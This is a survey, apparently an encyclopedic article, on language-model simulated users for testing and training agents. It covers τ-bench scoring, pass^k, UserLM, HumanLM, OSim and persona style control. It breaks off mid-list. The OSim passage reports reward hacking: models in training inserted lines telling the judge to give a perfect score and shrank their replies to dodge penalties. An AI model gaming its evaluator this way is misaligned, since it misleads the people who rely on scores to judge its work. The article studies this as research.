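# Simulated users for testing and training conversational agents: style, willingness and disclosure

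## What a simulated user does

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system, called the agent. The agent might change flight bookings, troubleshoot a phone or write code. Its developers need many conversations to test and improve it, and recruiting people for all of them is slow and expensive, so they have a second program write the user's messages. That program is now usually a large language model, the same kind of system that drives the agent. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) set the ambitious goal of a program that can simulate every action a specific user may take on a specific task with a specific system. Most working simulators are simpler, often just a general-purpose model with a page of instructions.

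### One conversation, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, set a pattern that much current work follows. Each task includes an instruction for the simulated user and a record of the database changes that a correct agent would make, and the agent sees neither.

In one of the retail tasks, the model's instruction is to play Yusuf Rossi, zip code 19122, whose order has arrived. He wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one with no backlight. These facts and preferences are the hidden goal. The instruction also includes a brief persona, a description of who the user is and how he behaves. Rossi is detail-oriented and wants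 everything dealt with in one go.

The agent starts with the shop's policy document and 15 functions, or tools, most of which look up or change entries in a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The policy, whose rules Rossi doesn't know, requires the agent to establish the customer's identity first and to get an explicit yes before changing anything. The agent can exchange items from an order only once, so it has to collect the full list beforehand. At the start, it doesn't know who is writing or what he wants.

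The simulated user writes the first message. The agent then either replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, only the agent sees the result, and the agent acts again. If it replies, the reply joins the conversation history and the simulated user writes its next message. This continues until the simulated user produces a stop signal or the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions.

Yao and colleagues print a full run of the Rossi task, with GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated user opened with the order number and mentioned "a couple of exchanges". The agent asked for an email address, which the instruction doesn't contain. The simulated user stayed in character, saying it was not comfortable sharing an email address in chat and asking whether a name and zip code would do. It then described the keyboard it wanted. The agent found the RGB version out of stock and offered two alternatives, and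 the simulated user answered as its hidden goal dictated. The agent asked for confirmation and made the exchange. The simulated user brought up the thermostat only after the exchange went through. The agent found the right model and attempted a second exchange, but the system rejected it because the first had already changed the order's status. The agent then transferred the customer to a human.

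That run scores zero. The scoring program compares only the final database, not the conversation, with the annotated one, in which a single exchange covers both items. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain certain facts, such as a refund amount. The reward is the product of the two checks, $r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$, and each is either 0 or 1. For this to be fair, only one final database can count as correct, so the task writers had to keep adding preferences, such as Rossi's about backlights, until no ambiguity remained.

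The check is quick and objective but narrow. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that exchanged the items without asking for confirmation would break the shop's policy and could still score 1. They attribute Rossi's score of 0 to the agent, which had the one-exchange rule in its policy and a hint that more than one item was coming. That seems fair, but the simulated user never mentioned its instruction to get everything done in one go. If it had named both items at the start, the run might well have ended differently.

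Runs vary because the model playing the user samples its wording anew each time. Yao and colleagues therefore repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* trials succeed, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. An agent that succeeds in six trials out of eight has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only 21%. On retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of under 25%. Agents have improved since, but the gap remains. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applied the same kind of database check to 507 business workflows, and Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 66.5% on one attempt to 47.5% when it had to succeed twenty times in a row.

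Rossi can only talk, but the simulated user in the telecom domain of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also has tools. It can read the status bar of a mock phone, switch off airplane mode or reseat the SIM card, and the agent has to talk it through the repair. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks but only 34% of telecom tasks. Its telecom score rose by 18 points when the agent was given all the tools and the user was removed, so a good part of the difficulty came from having to work through a user.

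The mock phone also made the simulated user more dependable, because the user could report what the phone showed and had less to make up. Human annotators found simulator errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. Most of these errors were harmless, but in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones, the simulated user's mistake kept the agent from completing the task. Some failures counted in τ-bench scores may therefore be due to the simulator rather than the agent. Sierra, the company behind both earlier versions, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. It corrected many faulty tasks and added banking tasks and voice calls. In a comparison with voice agents, Sierra reported that text agents that reason before answering scored about 85%.

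### Testing, training and rating

In a test like τ-bench, the simulated user supplies the customer's turns but does not score the agent. More generally, Lin and Tomlin (2025) note in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* that the model that plays the user need not be the one that decides whether the agent succeeded. Developers sometimes ask a language model to read the finished conversation and rate the agent, perhaps as the customer would, but that is a separate role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure the two roles separately in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, because a model can resemble people in one and differ from them in the other.

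A rating is also not a reliable substitute for a database check. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and scored them both ways. The language-model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the agent made a database change it should not have made, and the judge passed at least ten of them.

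Training runs the same loop and uses the score as the reward for reinforcement learning, which shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained agents on 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-4o as the simulated user, making eight attempts at each task and giving each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Attempt *i* gets an advantage of $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts in eight succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the agent's words and tool calls in the successful attempts more likely. The simulated user's words are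 left out of this calculation. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them.

The settings that Zhao and colleagues report (25 passes over the tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass) amount to about 33,000 conversations, too many to recruit people for. A simulated conversation cost Yao and colleagues about 61 cents in 2024, counting both the simulated user and the agent, and cost Barres and colleagues under 15 cents in 2025.

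Besides saving money, simulated users let a developer give two agents the same customer with the same hidden goal. This is hard to arrange with people, who remember the first attempt. An agent early in training also makes mistakes that no real customer should have to put up with, such as cancelling the wrong order. However, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people.

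### From agendas to language models

Researchers built simulated users well before language models could hold a conversation. Some wrote rules by hand, and others estimated probabilities from recorded dialogues. An early statistical model predicted the user's next move from the system's last one. It was easy to train, but its simulated user kept changing its goal and repeating itself.

*The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) gives the simulator a goal and a to-do list. The goal has constraints (a bar, in the centre, that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The to-do list, or agenda, is a stack of things still to say. Each constraint becomes a statement, each request becomes a question, and a goodbye sits at the bottom. On each turn, the simulator takes one or more items off the top. What the system says can add new items. If it suggests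 a bar in the wrong part of town, for example, a correction goes on top of the stack.

The agenda is "hidden" because recordings contain what people said but not what they were still planning to say. Schatzmann and Young estimated it with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between inferring the unseen states and updating the model's probabilities to fit them. They needed a simulator because a dialogue system cannot learn by trial and error from a fixed set of recordings, which has no replies to questions that nobody asked in it. A system trained on their simulated user beat a hand-written one on task completion and user satisfaction, and it still performed well in a study with 36 people.

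The agenda simulator used dialogue acts, which are labels for moves such as stating a preference or asking for an address, and it could make only the moves on its list. Simulators built on language models don't have that limit, so no designer had to foresee that Rossi might be guarded about his email address. But designers have less control over them, because an agenda determines which item comes next, while a language model may not follow the order its prompt gives. Balog and Zhai list behavioural hallucination among the weaknesses of these newer simulators.

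### Style, willingness and disclosure

Designers want to control a simulated user's style, willingness and disclosure. Suppose the agent asks Rossi what he would like to exchange, and for what. A plain answer would be, "I'd like to swap the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches." Each reply below changes one of these qualities and keeps the other two the same.

| What changes | Reply |
|---|---|
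| Communication style | "hey its the keyboard, want a similar one but w clicky switches" |
| Willingness | "I'd like to swap the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. If this takes more than one more message, I'm leaving." |
| Disclosure | "I'd like to swap the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home." |

Communication style is how the simulated user phrases things, whatever the content, including length, politeness, hedging and typing habits. Willingness is how far it cooperates, including its patience, trust, effort and readiness to leave. Disclosure is which parts of the hidden goal it reveals, when, and in response to what. In the Rossi run, the reply that mentions the thermostat could have saved the task, because the agent would have known about both items before the exchange went through. The sloppy typist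 gives the agent the same facts and time as the plain answer, while the impatient customer gives it the same facts but less time to find out the rest.

Willingness and disclosure are the hardest two to tell apart, because a customer who refuses to answer a question also reveals nothing. Asking a better question usually separates them. If the agent asks whether there is anything else to exchange, a cooperative user who hadn't yet mentioned a thermostat they want to exchange will bring it up, while an unwilling user may not bother.

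Some recent benchmarks separate these controls. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, the simulated user is instructed to answer only what the agent explicitly asks. When the agent asks which friend paid for the concert tickets, the user gives the friend's name but not the amount owed, which the agent must ask for separately. *UserSWE* (2026), a test for coding agents, stores the task's facts separately from the persona, which sets the user's clarity, direction and stubbornness. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) quantifies disclosure as the proportion of order numbers, flight dates and similar details that the user gives in the first turn.

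Other designs vary several traits at once. For their telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues wrote a "Hard" persona, a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions, is baffled by technical terms and shares information only when specifically asked. Agents tended to do worse with the librarian than with the "Easy" persona, a patient 41-year-old office administrator, but the comparison doesn't show which of the librarian's traits lowered their performance.

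## Building the simulator: prompts, hidden states and training on human messages

Yusuf Rossi was a role-played simulator, a general assistant model prompted to act as a user. A trained simulator is a model whose developers have adjusted its weights so that it writes user turns. Other methods fall between these two, changing the description the model is given but not the model itself.

### Role-play by prompt

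*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) includes a short but typical role-play prompt. It tells the model that it is a human user of an AI system and gives it a goal. It also says that users make typos, skip punctuation and are lazy, because typing takes effort. It instructs the model to spread its information over several turns and not to overdo any of these behaviors. On later turns, the model also receives the conversation so far, and it returns either the next message or a marker that ends the conversation. A designer can change the simulated user by editing the prompt.

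The model's developers trained it for the opposite role, that of the assistant. They rewarded complete, well-organised answers and a readiness to go along with the other party, whereas people asking for help tend to write no more than they need to, leave things out and stick to their original goal. Naous and colleagues tested whether a model playing the user slips back into the assistant's role. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time.

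*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users write too tidily. It gave GPT-4o the goals behind 600 real conversations, and a language-model judge found that the linguistic style of its messages matched the real user's in 6% of cases. When one student had typed "can u list three things that the government does", the simulated version opened with "Hi there!" and asked in full sentences. Stronger instructions cause a different problem. Models told to be an angry customer overact, and some add stage directions such as sniffling.

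Zhu and colleagues got better results by drawing the instructions from real users' chat logs and pairing each one with the user's own words to show how strong the habit should be. The match rate, averaged over style, temperament, expertise, information-sharing and pacing, rose from 24% to 45%. Even with these prompts, GPT-4o matched the user's linguistic style only 26% of the time.

### UserLM and the human half of chat logs

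Naous and colleagues changed the model instead. They took WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and trained a model called UserLM to predict the human's messages rather than the assistant's. At turn $k$ it learns the distribution

$$P(u_k \mid \text{intent}, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}),$$

where $u$ stands for a user message and $a$ for an assistant message. A conversation with $K$ user turns yields $K+1$ training examples, one for each message and one for a special marker after the assistant's last reply. From that last example the model learns when people stop.

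For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the intent, a one-sentence summary of what the person wanted. Without an intent, a designer can't steer the simulator towards a task, but if the intent includes every detail, the simulator just copies them out. So a chat about allergy tablets, appetite and sugar is summarised as a wish to learn about losing weight and the effect of certain medicines on it, and UserLM has to generate the wording itself.

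The training set came to 343,951 conversations, and the test set contained only other users. Naous and colleagues started from a base model, one that had learned to continue text but had no training as an assistant. They checked the fit with perplexity, $\exp(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which measures how much each word or word fragment of the real messages surprises the model. Lower is better. On PRISM, a separate set of conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.4 and an assistant model of the same size scored 36.3. They also ran six behavioural tests:

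| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages (%) | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the stated intent (%) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Stopping where the real user stopped (F1, out of 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Rated human by an AI-text detector (%) | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Stayed in the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
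| Kept to its goal when offered something else (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

UserLM-8b beat both prompted models on every test in the table, and enlarging UserLM from one billion to eight billion parameters improved every score. Using a stronger assistant, by contrast, didn't reliably produce a better simulated user. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller prompted model at stopping, staying in role and keeping to its goal, but better on the other three tests. These results don't fully support Naous and colleagues' conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators.

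Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant with two simulated users, GPT-4o and UserLM-8b, on 65 maths and programming tasks, running each task ten times with each simulator. The assistant solved 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as the more realistic estimate.

The breakdown by task gives some reason for doubt. The success rate fell only from 70% to 63% on programming tasks, but from 85% to 46% on maths. Solving the maths problems required every piece of information in them, and UserLM-8b conveyed 76.5% of the pieces on average, compared with GPT-4o's 97.1%, so in many of the failures the assistant may never have had the whole problem. Because UserLM-8b's unfiltered output wasn't good enough, the researchers also blocked its stop marker, threw away messages of more than 25 words and barred it from starting a message with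 "I", "You" or "Here". Real users omit things too, but nobody had people attempt the same 65 tasks, so it's hard to say which score is closer to what real users would get.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that UserLM-8b, when free to end the conversation, can also quit before it has conveyed everything the task requires. The researchers trained its successor, UserLM-2.0, first on human turns and then with reinforcement learning over whole conversations. A language-model judge had proved unreliable at telling real conversations from simulated ones, so the reward for naturalness comes from a second model that the researchers keep retraining to do this. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of task intents, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

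### HumanLM and the state behind a message

A simulator that imitates people's wording can learn their emojis and still get their opinions backwards. For example, someone who dislikes a policy might write "bad idea" or praise it sarcastically. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanLM* that models trained by plain imitation frequently took the opposite side from the real person.

HumanLM takes as input a persona, summarised from a person's earlier posts, and a context such as a news story or a conversation. Before replying, it generates a hidden state in ordinary language. The state covers six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion (for example, "empathy toward victims") and communication (whether the person is direct or indirect, and whether they assert or ask).

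Nobody recorded what these people felt, so the reward has to be based on what they wrote. For a given context, HumanLM produces several candidate states along one dimension. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, scores the candidates side by side, from 0 to 1, for consistency with the person's actual reply. GRPO, the group-comparison method that Zhao and colleagues used on agents, then makes the better candidates more likely. HumanLM also writes full replies, which the judge scores the same way. Scoring the states separately shows which part the model got wrong. With only a single score for the reply, one with the right emotion and the wrong stance could score as high as one with the right stance and the wrong emotion.

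Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including YouTube comments, book reviews and work emails. A different judge model gave HumanLM an average alignment score of 13.2 out of 100. The best alternative, which used reinforcement learning on replies alone, scored 10.4, and plain imitation scored 6.5, so all three scores were low. On conversations with AI assistants, the part most relevant to testing agents, HumanLM scored 6.1, its nearest rival 5.8 and UserLM 2.5. That part of the data has no user profiles, which may explain HumanLM's small gain.

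In a separate study, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it. Participants rated HumanLM's version the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. The evidence is stronger for predicting a person's opinion than for simulating them in conversation.

Designers rarely have a full persona. Choi's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* addresses this by training HumanLM with each of the persona's five fields (demographics, interests, values, communication and statistics) hidden with 60% probability in every example. Scores on the Reddit opinions rose by 15%. With only one field, the model kept 86–90% of its full-persona performance, and the communication field alone worked nearly as well as all five.

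### UserLM-R1 and states that change

A customer's patience on the sixth message depends on what happened in the first five, so a simulated conversation needs a state that carries over from one message to the next. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a simulator built around this idea. Despite the name, it comes from a different group, mostly at the Chinese company Meituan. It also covers a different setting, in which the agent contacts the user to sell something or check details, and the user may have good reason to resist.

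The fixed part of the profile holds background, personality, manner of speaking and daily routine. The changing part holds memories relevant to the call, a list of main and minor concerns, a plan for the next move, and levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. Before each reply, the model infers the agent's goal, checks the listed concerns, plans a move, updates the four levels and adjusts its tone. It uses the updated profile in the next turn.

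Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on generated conversations that included this reasoning. They then applied GRPO with two kinds of reward. The first is rule-based and checks that the reasoning and the required fields are present and long enough. The second uses rubrics to score whether the reply fits the profile, whether the reasoning is sound, whether the reply follows the reasoning, and whether the simulated user spots a trap and pushes back.

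In one of the 220 test dialogues with traps, a repair shop quotes 400 yuan for a phone screen and presents labour, adhesive and a screen protector as mandatory. Qwen3-32B, the starting model before training, checked that the items added up to 400 and accepted the quote. UserLM-R1 replied with a question about which parts of the 400 were absolutely necessary. In another dialogue, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified a discount as fake, but its reply accepted the discount anyway. Across all the traps, the 32-billion-parameter UserLM-R1 scored 76.6 out of 100, while the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 60.2.

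In ordinary conversations the advantage disappeared. UserLM-R1 scored 73.5 and DeepSeek-R1 73.6, and human evaluators preferred DeepSeek-R1 slightly more often. UserLM-R1's high score on trap dialogues is not very surprising, since its training rewarded resistance to traps. It looks like a good way to simulate a wary customer, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare its replies with those of real customers, so it is unclear whether real customers are that wary.

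### PersonaForge's memories and learned descriptions

Rossi's instruction included no email address, so the simulator improvised a refusal when the agent asked for one. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to fill such gaps in advance without changing the simulator's weights. A language model takes a real opening request from a chat log and describes a person who could plausibly have sent it, including their occupation, personality type, technical skill and field of knowledge. It then writes a scenario and a set of "connected memories", which are facts the simulated user can draw on when the agent asks for clarification.

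All this goes into a hidden prompt called SOUL, along with settings for message length, formality and emoji. At each turn the simulator reads the prompt and what the agent has just done, then writes a message following fixed rules. It keeps messages short, asks one question at a time, checks numbers and code, never mentions being an AI, and ends the conversation when the task is complete. A filter flags any message longer than 1,500 characters, because 99.2% of real follow-ups are shorter and a very long one may mean the simulator has started doing the agent's work.

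Lv and colleagues left sample messages out of the prompt because they found that the samples made the simulated users too alike. Zhu and colleagues found such samples essential. Both findings could be right, since Zhu and colleagues use only messages from the person they are imitating, so the samples differ from one profile to the next.

To see which parts of SOUL matter, Lv and colleagues trained an agent on 6,300 of the resulting conversations, then repeated the training with parts removed. The full version raised the agent's score on their benchmark from 76.2% to 80.3%. The score was 78.9% without the memories and 78.2% without the personality traits and flaws. Those drops are small compared with the uncertainty in the overall gain, which is estimated at between 1.9 and 6.4 points. The scores also measure how useful the conversations are for training, not how closely they resemble people's.

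When a language model guesses at a persona, it has no information about which details will change the simulator's behaviour. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find these details by trial and error. The model reads a real conversation and writes two descriptions, one of the task and one of the user's behaviour. A simulator uses them to hold a new conversation, and a judge compares it with the original and explains what the descriptions missed. The small model then rewrites the descriptions and is trained on the rewritten version, so that it learns to write the better one on the first attempt.

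On 700 conversations, simulators that used the trained model's descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity, compared with 3.90 for those that used descriptions by the far larger GPT-5.5. Training had made the descriptions more concrete. Where the untrained model might describe a user as "goal-oriented", the trained one would write that the user adds constraints gradually instead of listing them at the start. The two halves can also be recombined, so a designer can give Rossi's typing style to someone else. When Mehri and colleagues took the behaviour description from one of a person's conversations and used it for another task, it worked only modestly better than a stranger's, though even a stranger's description worked much better than none.

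### OSim, a general model of human behaviour

*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious project of this kind. It trained OSim on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chat logs, forum threads and psychology experiments. Many of these records lack information about who is speaking or why, so a language model wrote a character profile and a goal for each. That model received only the first 60% of a conversation's turns, which kept it from revealing how the conversation ended.

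Zhou and colleagues first trained a base model to predict the human side of this corpus. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of 23 tests of human simulation. Finally, they trained the first-stage model on the specialists' best outputs, about 59,000 examples. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6 over the 23 tests, close to GPT-5.5 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 65.5, and it came first or tied for first on eight of them. On τ-bench tasks, which were not in its training data, its reactions to the agent were close to those of real users.

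The gains came mostly from the later stages. Without the 21.4 million interactions, the same base model reached 63.8. An ordinary assistant model that skipped the first stage reached 66.0, slightly better than OSim. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding of Naous and colleagues that a base model is the better starting point. Enough reinforcement learning on the right tasks may override the assistant habits, though the 23 tests include reasoning puzzles on which an assistant model has an advantage. The first stage did change how the model wrote. Its replies shrank to human length, and it used stock openers such as "I'd be happy to" less than half as often.

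During reinforcement learning, the specialist models raised their scores in ways that didn't make them more human. In role-played social encounters, a judge rated the conversation on several counts, including the relationship between the speakers. In 20–25% of cases, the model inserted lines into the dialogue declaring that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues added a detector that penalised such lines, which brought the rate close to zero. In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for each mistake, so the model wrote as little as possible, with replies like "I'm fine". Zhou and colleagues changed the scoring to reward replies that were closer in length and wording to the real ones.

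These were only the tricks they caught, and the final tests used the same judge set-up as the training. A later paper, *MIMESIS* (2026), introduces a newer trained simulator and also compares OSim with GPT-5.5. OSim kept a large lead on one conversation test, 93 to 67, but scored 39 to GPT-5.5's 71 on Sotopia-Hard, a test of social skill. Zhou and colleagues had reported 49 for OSim and 32 for GPT-5.5 on a test of the same name. Since GPT-5.5's score more than doubled, the two groups almost certainly ran or scored the test differently, so OSim's lead there depends on the method used.

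### Cost, data and control

| Method | Cost of building it | Human data | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | Writing the prompt | None | Anything that fits in words, though the model may ignore or exaggerate it |
| UserLM | 227 hours on four graphics cards for the larger model | About 344,000 chat conversations | A general intent |
| HumanLM | Reinforcement learning with a judge model scoring each batch | Up to 216,000 responses, most with user profiles | The persona, even if incomplete |
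| UserLM-R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then reasoning before every message | Profiles based on forum users, but no human replies | Background, concerns, and starting trust and patience |
| PersonaForge | Generating and filtering profiles | Real opening requests and usage statistics | Persona, memories, style and rules |
| Learned descriptions | Training a small model, with simulated conversations at each step | 3,200 conversations, some of them simulated | Task and behaviour, separately |
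| OSim | Large-scale training, then 23 rounds of reinforcement learning | 21.4 million interactions | Character, role and goal |

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that trained simulators often reproduce human behaviour better than prompted ones but are harder to adapt to a new kind of user or agent. How much this matters depends on the test. UserLM-8b added demands in 44% of its simulated conversations, such as a name for a function or a ban on some built-in command. These extra demands may add welcome variety to an open-ended trial of a coding assistant. But in a τ-bench task, only one final state of the database counts as correct, so a competent agent could fail if the simulated customer Rossi suddenly asked for a white keyboard.

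## Controlling communication style

Changing a simulated user's communication style can change an agent's score even when the request stays the same. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles. They kept a rewrite only if it preserved the numbers and key details and a language-model judge agreed that it asked for the same thing. On ToolTalk, a test of agents that use tools, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 52.7% of conversations with the original wording. Indirect requests, which hint at a need instead of stating it, lowered the completion rate by 22.4 points and formal ones by 13.9, while casual typing made no significant difference. The indirect and formal requests mainly led agents to leave out required actions, a failure that a tester could miss by using only one style of user.

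Chen and colleagues rewrote fixed messages, so they could check each one. But a simulated user writes new messages during the conversation, so its designer has to specify the style in advance.

### Adjectives or target rates

Designers usually control a simulated user's style by describing a character. They might write that the user is anxious and needs reassurance, perhaps add a few example phrases, and leave the model to infer how such a person types. The alternative is to set target rates for features that a program can count.

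In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They borrow from sociolinguistics the idea that a persona emerges from recurring language choices. On this view, hedges, apologies and questions make someone an anxious customer, so the designer should specify those.

One method describes communication style with eight features: question rate, message length, hedging ("I think", "maybe"), politeness markers, filler words ("um"), words in capitals, internet acronyms ("lol") and affect valence (how positive or negative the wording is). A sociolinguist set each feature to none, low, medium or high for each of eight customer personas. The simulator's prompt includes these levels and a "behavioural contract" that turns them into commands about what the simulator must and must not do. For example, a high hedging level might become a command to hedge most statements.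 The contract also includes rules against the model's habits as an assistant.

One of the personas is the Anxious Inquirer. The adjective version describes this customer as hesitant, repetitive and apologetic, and includes sample lines such as "So if I do this, nothing bad will happen, right?" The rate version sets target levels instead. Suppose Yusuf Rossi, the τ-bench customer, has this persona and his neutral request is "I'd like to swap the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches." A version that meets the targets could be "Sorry to bother you, but could I maybe swap the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, please? I think that's okay, right? I'm a bit nervous about this."

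| Feature | Target | In the rewritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | High | "maybe", "I think" |
| Politeness markers | High | "Sorry to bother you", "please" |
| Question rate | High | Two questions |
| Message length | Medium | Three short sentences |
| Mood | Anxious | "I'm a bit nervous" |

Rossi still wants the same keyboard. But placing the hedge a few words later, as in "a similar one, maybe with clicky switches", would have made the clicky switches optional instead of required.

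### Scoring style from the transcript

Konnelly and colleagues score the simulated user's messages with code rather than a language-model judge. The code counts questions, words and capitals, and uses short word lists to find hedges, polite phrases, fillers and acronyms. VADER, an existing tool, scores sentiment.

Their adherence score checks whether personas with higher targets really show more of a feature. Eight personas make 28 pairs. For hedging, a pair counts as concordant if the persona with the higher target hedged more, and as discordant if it hedged less. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the score is Kendall's

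$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(28-T_t)(28-T_o)}},$$

where $T_t$ is the number of pairs with equal targets and $T_o$ the number with equal observed rates. A score of 1 means that hedging rises with the targets, 0 means no relationship, and a negative score means the order is reversed. Since only the order matters, a persona with a high target could hedge barely more than one with a low target and still score well.

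A separate distinguishability score compares conversations by the short strings of characters they contain, without using the eight features. It gives the chance that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### How the two specifications compared

Konnelly and colleagues tried ten models as the simulated user, one of them speaking instead of typing. The simulated users talked to five customer-service agents, with five scenarios per persona, for a total of 4,103 usable conversations. These are some of the results:

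| Simulated user | Adherence, adjectives | Adherence, rates | Distinguishability, adjectives | Distinguishability, rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (voice) | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Rates worked clearly better than adjectives for six of the ten models. The gains were largest for features that assistants rarely show. GPT-5 mini's adherence rose from 0 to 0.84 for acronyms and from 0.07 to 0.68 for hedging, but only from 0.60 to 0.74 for politeness, where adjectives already worked fairly well.

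The three Gemini set-ups and Google's smaller Gemma model barely responded to either specification. Konnelly and colleagues attribute this to the model family, but all four scored exactly zero for fillers and acronyms under both specifications, which would also happen if a technical fault kept the persona from reaching the model. The result needs checking before anyone rules these models out as simulators.

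Besides specifying rates, the rate version adds the behavioural contract and describes the user's attitudes more fully than the adjective version does. When Konnelly and colleagues removed the contract for GPT-5 mini, about 70% of the gain in adherence remained but only a third of the gain in distinguishability. Making the personas sound different from one another therefore depended largely on explicit commands.

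Meeting the targets didn't make the messages natural. Models met the politeness target by repeating "Thank you so much!" and put "um" at the start of sentences. Personas defined by what they lack, such as the terse Busy Multitasker, remained hard to distinguish from the others. The targets came from a sociolinguist's judgement, so a high adherence score doesn't show that real anxious customers write this way.

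In *UXBench Pro* (2026), adding retrieved examples of real users' messages to a profile brought the simulated messages closer to real users' wording for 11 of 12 models. The simulated users' feedback to the agent improved less consistently.

### Long-winded and chatty interviewees

A tester may care more about having many different users than about having one faithful persona. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi, 2026) generated users for two Japanese chatbots, one that interviews people about travel and one that interviews them about sweets. The users varied in elaborateness, which is how long-winded they are, and anthropomorphism, which is how far they treat the system as a human. Users high in anthropomorphism were supposed to talk to the chatbot as if it were a person and test it by abruptly changing the subject.

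For each chatbot, the researchers wrote ten personas by hand and reused them as a baseline. In the other four conditions, GPT-4o generated 100 new personas with no assigned traits, with one of the two traits, or with both. Each condition produced 100 interviews.

Elaborateness had a large effect. In the travel interviews, long-winded users averaged 50.7 words per message and concise ones 21.3. The standard deviation of message length was 18.2, compared with 7.0 for generated personas without assigned traits. Anthropomorphism had little effect on message length (30.1 words against 26.7), and Nakano and colleagues saw no major differences when they read the dialogues. This partly fits the argument for specifying behaviour, since "speaks concisely" is easier to act on than "views the system as a human". But changing the subject abruptly is also a concrete behaviour, and it made no visible difference.

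The long-winded users tended to drift into small talk, and the chatbot often failed to collect the information it needed from them. Apart from this observation, Nakano and colleagues measured only how varied the users' messages were. They did not test whether the variety uncovers more faults or matches that of real interviewees.

### SimulatorArena and the details that matter

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to find out which details about a user make simulated results more like human ones. The 107 participants held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, 450 in maths tutoring and 459 in document writing. They chose a maths problem or a writing topic, worked with an assistant and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Those being tutored also submitted an answer, and those writing a document also rated the finished document.

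GPT-4o then read each conversation and extracted a profile of the user with three parts:

- **Knowledge or preferences.** For tutoring, this records how well the student understands each concept the problem requires. For writing, it records preferences such as tone or how to sign off an email.
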